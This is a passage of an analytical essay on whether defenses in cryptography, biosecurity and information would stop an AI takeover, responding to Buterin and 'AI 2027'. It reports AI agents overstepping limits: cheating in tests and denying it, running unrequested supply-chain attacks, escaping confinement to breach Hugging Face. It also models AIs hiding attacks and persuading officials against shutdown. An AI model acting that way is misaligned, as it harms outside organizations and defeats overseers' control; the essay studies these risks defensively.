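(eavesdropper's advantage in recognizing the key) ≤ (advantage in solving the Diffie–Hellman problem)

The Diffie–Hellman problem is a calculation that cryptographers believe is too hard for ordinary computers. According to a theorem, anyone who could tell a Signal key from random noise just by eavesdropping could also solve this problem. If an AI found a fast way to solve it, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer guarantee that Signal keys are secure.

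On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers that made this worry more concrete. Its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The attack would require a quantum computer. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* quotes Anthropic's caveat that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems.

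Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued a joint statement. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, it said that US companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that the agencies, after consulting the companies, had concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the affected systems. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes that the government hasn't confirmed whether the warning concerns only Anthropic's published papers. In WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says his company received a briefing and calls the matter "a big deal".

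AI systems have produced new cryptographic attacks that experts take seriously, though no AI is publicly known to have broken an important cipher. Long-lived infrastructure therefore shouldn't depend on a single cipher that nobody can replace. The episode went well partly because the companies knew what their models had found and disclosed it, whereas a misaligned AI that found a practical attack would have strong reason to hide it.

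### Passwords, old equipment and slow repairs

Even a perfectly verified login system admits anyone who presents the right password or key, so an AI that steals or buys credentials can get in without exploiting a software flaw. It can also target the people who maintain the software. In July 2026, an agent pressured a software maintainer during tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. Physical security keys, narrow permissions and good logs help, mostly by limiting what a stolen account can do and exposing its misuse. None of them helps much when the organization itself has given the AI an account.

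Owners of old equipment may know exactly what is wrong with it and still be unable to fix it. According to Coin Insider's report on the NSA's advice, the cryptographic parts that let a device check its built-in software can be difficult or impossible to replace once the device is in use, so the owner may have to buy new hardware. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that their owners can't repair immediately. Isolation stops an intruder on the office network from reaching the controls, unless someone connects the two for convenience, and monitoring exposes an intruder who gets across anyway.

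The move to post-quantum encryption shows how unevenly repairs proceed. According to Coin Insider, Cloudflare has reported that the new encryption already protects 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network. Browser makers and a few large network companies can upgrade millions of people at once, but a water company has to send someone to each pumping station. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the migration, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Even Ethereum, which has money at stake in its code, is working to an internal deadline of 2029.

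Known flaws on unpatched machines are also easier for AI to exploit than new ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the software company noze, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities but 39 percent on a version that left out historical ones. These figures are secondhand, and the gap may partly reflect Astra having seen the older flaws in training, but machines that still have those flaws would be at risk either way.

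In a June 2026 statement quoted by CyberScoop, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that advanced AI hacking would become broadly available within the year, which would leave utilities little time to prepare. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI could transform defense but won't do so automatically. Somebody has to pay for the repairs and organize them, and a vulnerable water company can delay both even when the tools are free.

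### How far AI attackers got in 2026

AISI has made the most useful public measurements of the middle steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a test in which an attacker takes over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and performance was still improving at that limit.

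Mythos Preview initially failed a second test, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial ones. About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

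These results are impressive, but the networks were undefended. AISI gave the models initial access, so the tests don't measure whether they could break in. There were no active defenders, no penalties for setting off alarms, and no attempts to recover the network afterwards. An attacker in these conditions can keep trying after a failure, and five independent tries at Cooling Tower, each with a 30 percent chance of success, would give about an 83 percent chance of at least one success. A company that detects the first failed attempt and blocks further ones can keep the attacker's chance near 30 percent without improving its software. Monitoring may therefore be the best option for an organization that can't afford to rebuild its software.

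*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that Astra averaged 100 percent on network-attack challenges, compared with 94 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 percent, while scores for evading detection were nearly equal, at 52 and 51 percent. Irregular judged Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but found that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". That finding favors hardening, although OpenAI's results with the browser and the operating system suggest that hardening doesn't reliably stop such attacks.

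Defenders need time to install hardened software, so it matters how quickly AI models improve at cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Another two years at that rate would multiply that length by more than thirty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that the latest models were on a longstanding trend. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above AISI's trend line, and AISI says it can't yet tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

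### Attacks that nobody asked for

In most of these tests, people told the model to attack, so the results show its ability but not what it would do unprompted. AISI has some evidence on unprompted behavior from tracking how often models cheat, which it defines as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve their task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, and models often failed to admit it when questioned.

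The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a more serious example. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organizations will later install, so one successful attack can compromise many of them. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

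OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the model, nevertheless describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, citing a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well in ordinary programming and still overstep when it is assigned to break into systems. Anyone relying on hardening should plan for the higher rate.

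Some attacks have reached real organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's July 30 disclosure that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three outside organizations. The breaches happened during tests dating back to April, because the testers had misconfigured them. Code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. No model in this account was trying to take over anything, but the gap of months between the first breach and the disclosure suggests that nobody was monitoring the tests very closely.

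In the largest incident, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped their confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack that lasted from July 11 to 13. The research organization METR reconstructed their behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, a much more modest goal than takeover.

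Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. During that week, the people best placed to shut the agents down didn't know they had a reason to. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with US frontier models, the models' safety restrictions got in the way. Axios reports that it turned instead to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Attackers can download GLM 5.2 too, but the case supports Buterin's and Naam's demand for broad access, since Hugging Face could investigate without asking an American AI company for permission.

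## Would biodefense stop a pathogen released by an AI?

Many biodefenses, such as masks, are physical objects that a capable AI can't disable over the internet, which gives them an advantage over security software. Good biodefenses could probably keep most airborne diseases from spreading if nearly everyone had them before an attack, but in 2026 few people do. In a takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, where the AI releases the virus last, after humans have lost control, stopping the virus completely would save lives but wouldn't put humans back in charge.

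In the earlier example of a pathogen route, screening DNA orders targets the pathogen's production, while early detection, clean air, protective equipment and vaccines target its spread. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organization RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, and recommends several layers. One of these, restricting access to AI models, does little when the model itself is the attacker.

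### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy custom DNA from specialized companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer looks suspicious before filling, delaying or rejecting the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between having biological know-how on a computer and being able to use it. A misaligned AI that needed custom DNA would face the same check as a human criminal.

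American rules on screening have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding under President Biden, which President Trump reversed in 2025. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Those suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that NIST, the government's standards agency, has tested. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must not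 run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, and two bipartisan bills are before Congress. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which also calls for mandatory screening. But by ChinaTalk's count, about 34 percent of the world's providers are in China, and one supplier with lax rules can defeat the system. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty.

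*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the funder Sentinel Bio would count as victory by 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If we use these figures to estimate the chance of catching one order sent to a random supplier, we get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But a buyer who could keep trying would still have about an 81 percent chance of getting at least one of five independent orders through. The new American policy's requirement that screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI therefore adds a lot of protection. A real attacker wouldn't choose suppliers at random, so Sentinel Bio also wants outsiders to remain unsure which ones might let an order through.

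Screening software also needs regular repair. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that thousands of AI-redesigned versions of worrying proteins could get past it undetected. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the tests were run on computers and didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, and *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, says the updated software can flag proteins of concern even after such redesign. This is encouraging, but the fix depended on the people who found the gap choosing to report it, as with the attacks on cryptography that Anthropic disclosed.

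### What AI help did for novices

Lack of laboratory skill is also a barrier to making a pathogen, though not a deliberate defense. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice lowers this barrier. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the central series of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

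The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The finding is more trustworthy than most in this area because the researchers registered their analysis before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges determined the results.

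That result applies only to models from mid-2025, however. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. So the novices were held back partly by poor advice, which AI companies are quickly improving, and partly by a lack of hands-on lab skill. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Even a new trial showing no effect would be only limited reassurance, because an AI attempting takeover wouldn't need novices if it could hire or deceive trained people.

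### Noticing an outbreak early

Most tests for infection look for a specific target. PCR, the standard laboratory method during Covid, copies known stretches of genetic code, so it can miss a virus nobody has sequenced. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, and software then searches for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common. The nonprofit SecureBio has used it on American wastewater, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has collected samples from arriving travelers and aircraft. Sequencing of indoor air is still mostly experimental.

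In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin argues that wide use of such sequencing would make it hard for a quiet virus to spread worldwide without setting off an alarm. It would probably make secrecy harder. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised a week sooner comes when about a fifth as many people have caught the disease. But sewage is full of harmless organisms that nobody has cataloged, so analysts have to decide which strange sequences matter, and officials have to act before many people look ill. The benefit depends heavily on how people respond to the warning, and nobody can measure it with a randomized trial in a real pandemic.

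### Cleaner air and better masks

Filters and ventilation remove infectious particles from a room, and ultraviolet light makes them harmless. All three work without a diagnosis, so they can reduce the spread of a disease before anyone knows it exists.

Trials of ultraviolet air disinfection have had very different results. Escombe and colleagues (2009) exposed guinea pigs to air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima. About 35 percent became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5 percent when ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling were on. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet units in the shared areas of Australian care homes, where residents also breathed untreated air in their bedrooms. Respiratory infections were about 9 percent less common with the units on, a difference that may have been chance, although a secondary analysis did find a small benefit. The lamps in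 Lima treated nearly all the air that could infect the guinea pigs. To get the same effect, a city would have to treat the air in many homes, buses and restaurants.

Conventional ultraviolet lamps have to point away from people because they can harm eyes and skin. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that penetrates living tissue much less, so they can shine into an occupied room. In a room-sized test chamber, they cut the number of live airborne bacteria by about 98 percent. Companies already sell them, but few buildings have them, and no large trials have yet measured their effect on infections. Better air filters are more common, mostly in hospitals and well-run offices.

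A respirator, a mask that seals against the face, protects its wearer even in a building with bad air. Reusable ones can last for months, which would help if an attack interrupted supplies. Mask trials tend to measure both how well masks filter and how people respond to a campaign to wear them. In Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) gave out free masks and promoted them in villages, which raised proper use from 13 to 42 percent. Symptomatic Covid infections fell by about 9 percent. A deadlier disease would presumably persuade more people to wear masks, if they could get them in time.

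### How fast a vaccine can arrive

Covid vaccines show that this layer can be strong but arrive late. In the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, 8 people in the vaccinated group developed Covid, compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, an efficacy of 95 percent. Britain authorized the vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The international coalition CEPI wants to shorten this to 100 days. Even that would be too slow on its own, because an unchecked outbreak that doubled every three days would double 33 times in that period, enough to reach everyone on Earth. Clean air, masks and isolation would have to hold the disease back in the meantime.

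Investment has been uneven. In August 2025 the US government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines particularly quickly. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab's work will include using AI to discover vaccines and medicines. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that such uses of AI deserve at least as much attention as the dangers. AI could speed up vaccine design, though manufacturing and safety trials take up much of the remaining time.

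### Buterin's arithmetic, with adoption included

Buterin estimates what several of these layers could do together. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission 4 times, that people learning immediately that they need to quarantine could cut it 3 times, and that a fairly crude boost to the immune system of the airways could cut it 1.5 times. Multiplying these gives

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if defenses push the actual number, R, below 1. Epidemiologists often put the R0 of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, at 12 to 18. With an R0 of 15, an 18-fold cut would bring R down to about 0.83, so Buterin's claim that his package would stop even measles holds for most of that range. With an R0 of 18, R would fall only to 1.

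This assumes that everybody has the full package. Suppose instead that a share c of people does, and that each of them spreads the disease 18 times less than an unprotected person. Then

R = R0 × ((1 − c) + c/18)

R falls below 1 when adoption, c, exceeds (18/17) × (1 − 1/R0). That means about 99 percent adoption for an R0 of 15 and about 71 percent for an R0 of 3, roughly the R0 of the original Covid strain.

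| Share of people protected | R if R0 = 3 | R if R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 71% | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Partial adoption still slows an outbreak. At 90 percent adoption, a disease with an R0 of 15 keeps spreading, but one initial case leads to about 58 new cases in the fifth round of transmission, compared with about 760,000 without the defenses. The slower spread could give people weeks to distribute masks or a vaccine.

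The model assumes that people mix at random, but unprotected people often live and work together, so an outbreak could continue in one town after it had died out nationally. The model also leaves out any reduction in protected people's own chance of catching the disease and counts only how much they spread it, which makes the thresholds too high. It treats clean air as protecting individuals, but a filter in a school protects every child there, whether or not their parents know about biodefense. The three layers may also overlap. For example, someone who stays at home after a positive test still shares air with their family, and office filters don't help with that.

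Buterin offers his three figures as rough illustrations. The result from the Lima trial is close to his 4, but the one from the Australian care homes is about 1.1, which would reduce the effect of the whole package from a factor of 18 to about 5. Even universal adoption would then leave R at about 3 for a disease like measles, and stopping a disease with an R0 of 3 would require about 84 percent adoption. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Buterin, since the care homes treated only part of their air and he imagines much fuller coverage. His other two figures are harder to check, because people don't yet own devices that reveal an unknown infection within hours, and no large trial has shown that a general immune boost gives lasting protection against many airborne diseases at once.

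He would answer that *AI 2027* doesn't describe present conditions. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He seems right about manufacturing capacity, but he assumes that the second-strongest AI is on those people's side. Demski's argument about cooperating AIs gives reason to doubt that.

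### Would a partial failure be enough to deter an AI?

Buterin says that even with biodefense, a full biological war with an AI would be "extremely dangerous". But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking, because it would have a lot to lose.

Deterrence can work even with defenses far too weak to be relied on in a war. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values complete victory at 100, its current position at 80 and a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of complete victory is above 80 percent. If biodefense lowers that chance from 95 to 70 percent, the AI does better by not attacking, even though an attack would probably succeed.

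Deterrence works much less well if the AI expects to lose its position anyway. An AI that thinks people are about to shut it down might value its current position at 30, and a 70 percent chance of success would then be worth taking. Deterrence is therefore most reliable against an AI that is secure and expects to stay so, but people may already have lost control to such an AI. They would survive, which matters enormously, but they would not regain control. The AI could also wait for defenses to decay, or choose a method that biodefense doesn't affect.

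### The three preconditions

Buterin says that his countermeasures depend on three preconditions, at least if they are to protect more than a small community of enthusiasts.

The first is that local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, including biodefense, and that the attacking AI doesn't control all of them. He is unsure whether this will hold, and worries that governments might get lazy and all depend on one contractor such as Palantir. Centralization does have advantages. Under the new American screening policy, NIST will maintain both the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, which should make suppliers' screening more consistent. But a mistake or sabotage at NIST could affect every certified supplier at once. Independent checks by other countries would reduce that risk, though they would duplicate some work.

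The second precondition is that the AI can't hack everyone's defenses and switch them off. Masks and simple filters can't be hacked, but sensors, alarms and screening software share the weaknesses of other networked systems. If an attacker silenced the early warnings, Buterin's package would lose its factor of 3 and cut transmission by a factor of 6 instead of 18. Containing a pathogen with an R0 of 3 would then require 80 percent adoption, and even universal adoption would only reduce an R0 of 15 to 2.5. Devices that work offline would help. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

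The third is that the AI doesn't control people's information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Even without an AI persuading people to do nothing, more than half of people in the Bangladesh campaign still didn't wear a mask properly, and Buterin himself blames Covid mandates for a political backlash. The adoption figures in the table are therefore partly forecasts of trust. This problem affects defenses that work in the background, such as filters a landlord installs once, less than those that require everyone to decide during an emergency.

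### Diseases that don't fit the calculation

The reproduction number doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't spread from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the US and killed five, according to the Hindustan Times. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. Filters and respirators can still reduce exposure to such an agent, and drugs can help people who are exposed, but quarantine doesn't help because they don't infect others. Such an agent is a less plausible means of taking over a country because it harms only the people it reaches directly, though it could cause enough disruption to help with another route to takeover.

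The defenses in Buterin's calculation, such as masks, would also do little to protect crops and livestock. A serious outbreak among them could disrupt food supplies without infecting any people. Farmers and governments would need separate surveillance, resistant crop varieties, animal vaccines and food reserves.

Buterin concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He expects that mirror life couldn't produce the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*, and he thinks it is intuitively clearer how to defend against it. The second judgment looks too confident. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. Filters would presumably still catch mirror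 bacteria, since filtering depends on a particle's size, not the orientation of its molecules. But clean indoor air wouldn't protect farms or forests, and no one has tested a vaccine against an organism that doesn't exist. For now the main defense is an agreement among scientists not to build such organisms, which a misaligned AI would not be party to.

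## Would information defenses protect publics and officials from persuasion by an AI?

Buterin intends his third line, information defense, to keep an AI from talking people out of protecting themselves. The existing tools would probably make it somewhat harder for an AI to spread a lie to millions of people. They would do much less to protect an official whose own AI adviser is misaligned, and officials are often better targets than the public for an AI attempting a takeover.

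The public matters because voters choose governments, and because people who trust an AI too much, or each other too little, are unlikely to support restricting it. But changing millions of minds takes time, and much of the effort is visible. A few hundred officials, executives and engineers decide whether a powerful model keeps running, what it can access and who checks its work. An AI can influence a group that small in private, without changing public opinion. In *AI 2027*, two changed votes would have reversed the committee's 6–4 decision to keep using Agent-4.

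### How persuasive AI is now

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position. The experiments covered 707 issues. In the average setup, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

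Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person, which many people worry about, added less than one point to their effect. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply for a small model that anyone can download. The small model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, matching a much larger version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so persuasive AI isn't confined to the biggest companies.

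About 30 percent of the factual claims made by the most persuasive setups were wrong, compared with 16 percent on average. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors may therefore be mostly a by-product of making so many claims, and a defense that removed every false claim might leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The team included researchers from AISI and Oxford. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the questions, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for about eight hours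 of coaching, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

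The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more material. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation about something else, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

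### What the experiments leave open

Most of the persuasion wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the later experiments. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

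Those figures come from one or a few short conversations, whereas some people talk to a chatbot every day. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and that 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives a month. One conversation a month would then build up to

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

The same calculation for daily conversations gives more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. This is impossible, so later conversations must add less than earlier ones. Nobody knows how much less, and the researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

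The stakes were also low, since participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy or giving away £1. An official deciding whether to shut down a model would have colleagues, lawyers and rivals who might object, and would probably know more about the subject. AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew the issue well, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. But an AI adviser would have months rather than minutes to persuade its user, who would already trust it. The experiments are good evidence that AI can out-argue people in a short text conversation, but they provide little evidence about whether it could talk a defense minister into handing over control of weapons.

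### How Community Notes ranks corrections

Only approved users of X can write Community Notes, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. Until March 2022, a majority was enough to publish a note. X then began requiring agreement among people with different points of view, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. Its software infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using roughly this equation:

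rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Unlike in a majority vote, a group can't publish a note just by outnumbering its opponents. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. All 90 in the large camp like note A and all 10 in the small camp dislike it, while 80 percent of each camp like note B. Note A would win a majority vote, 90 percent to 80. But if we ignore the baseline and the raters' generosity, the equation fits A's ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the large camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one. Note B gets a helpfulness of 0.8 and no slant, so it ranks higher.

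Published notes work fairly well once they appear, but they usually appear late. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 61 percent relative to the comparison group. But the typical note arrived 18 hours after the post, and half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within little more than six hours. Notes therefore reduced total reposts by only about 15 percent. If notes had appeared two hours after each post, they would have reduced the total by an estimated 52 percent. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with smaller effects, a drop of 46 percent after a note and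 about 12 percent over a post's whole life.

These estimates cover only posts that received a published note, and most proposed notes are never published. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that only 11.5 percent of notes reached agreement on publication. Political posts are particularly difficult. In October 2026 the watchdog NewsGuard checked 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections and found notes on 13 of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026).

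AI can write corrections quickly, but it can't supply the human agreement needed to publish them. Since February 2026, X's own model, Grok, has drafted notes and revised them in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that these revisions made notes more helpful. However, X published these notes at a lower rate than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a first-hand account from 2026, describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers responded quickly, and both people and bots proposed notes, but none passed.

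This weakness matters for takeover because Buterin worries about an AI that makes people distrust each other. A system that waits for opposing camps to agree will publish less as they grow further apart, so a successful campaign to divide people would also disable some of the defense. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which the ranking was very accurate when everybody rated every note, but hid more good notes and published more bad ones when raters preferred to rate notes that shared their bias. An AI that controlled many contributor accounts might cause the same errors deliberately. X requires contributors to have a verified phone number and a six-month account history, which would slow such an AI but probably not stop one that could wait.

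### Markets, media labels and a less uniform internet

Prediction markets, Buterin's other favorite example, give people a financial reason to resist a persuasive story. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent. If an AI talks people into paying 60 cents, anyone who still thinks the probability is 30 percent can expect to earn about 30 cents per contract by betting against them. One well-informed trader with enough money can therefore correct the mistakes of many others.

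Prediction markets work best for frequent events with clear outcomes, such as elections. It would be hard to run a market on whether a company's AI is deceiving its developers, because if the deception succeeded, the judges would settle the market incorrectly. People who correctly bet on a takeover might also be unable to collect or spend their winnings. Markets could still help with narrower questions, such as whether an independent laboratory will reproduce a safety result by June, but an official would have to look at the price and be willing to act on it.

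Labels of origin help detect forgery. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program can attach a label with a cryptographically signed record of an image's origin and edits. A newsroom can use it to check whether a video of a general announcing a coup came from the camera listed in the record. The label can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a site that strips it, so a missing label is weak evidence of forgery until most genuine images have one. Even a perfect label can't show whether a genuine video is misleading or whether honest-looking advice has a hidden purpose.

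Labeling text as AI-generated seems less promising. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers haven't found that such labels make messages less persuasive. And an official who asks an AI adviser for help already knows that an AI wrote the answer.

Vitalik Buterin also wants a less uniform information system. He thinks the internet has slowly begun to fragment since Twitter dominated public debate, and he welcomes this despite the chaos. An AI that captured one platform's recommendation system would reach fewer people if users were spread across many platforms. But corrections would also reach fewer people, and separate communities might find it harder to agree on basic facts. The platforms may also be less separate than they seem. If their users all consult the same two or three chatbots, those chatbots can influence them all.

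### A personal AI that checks messages

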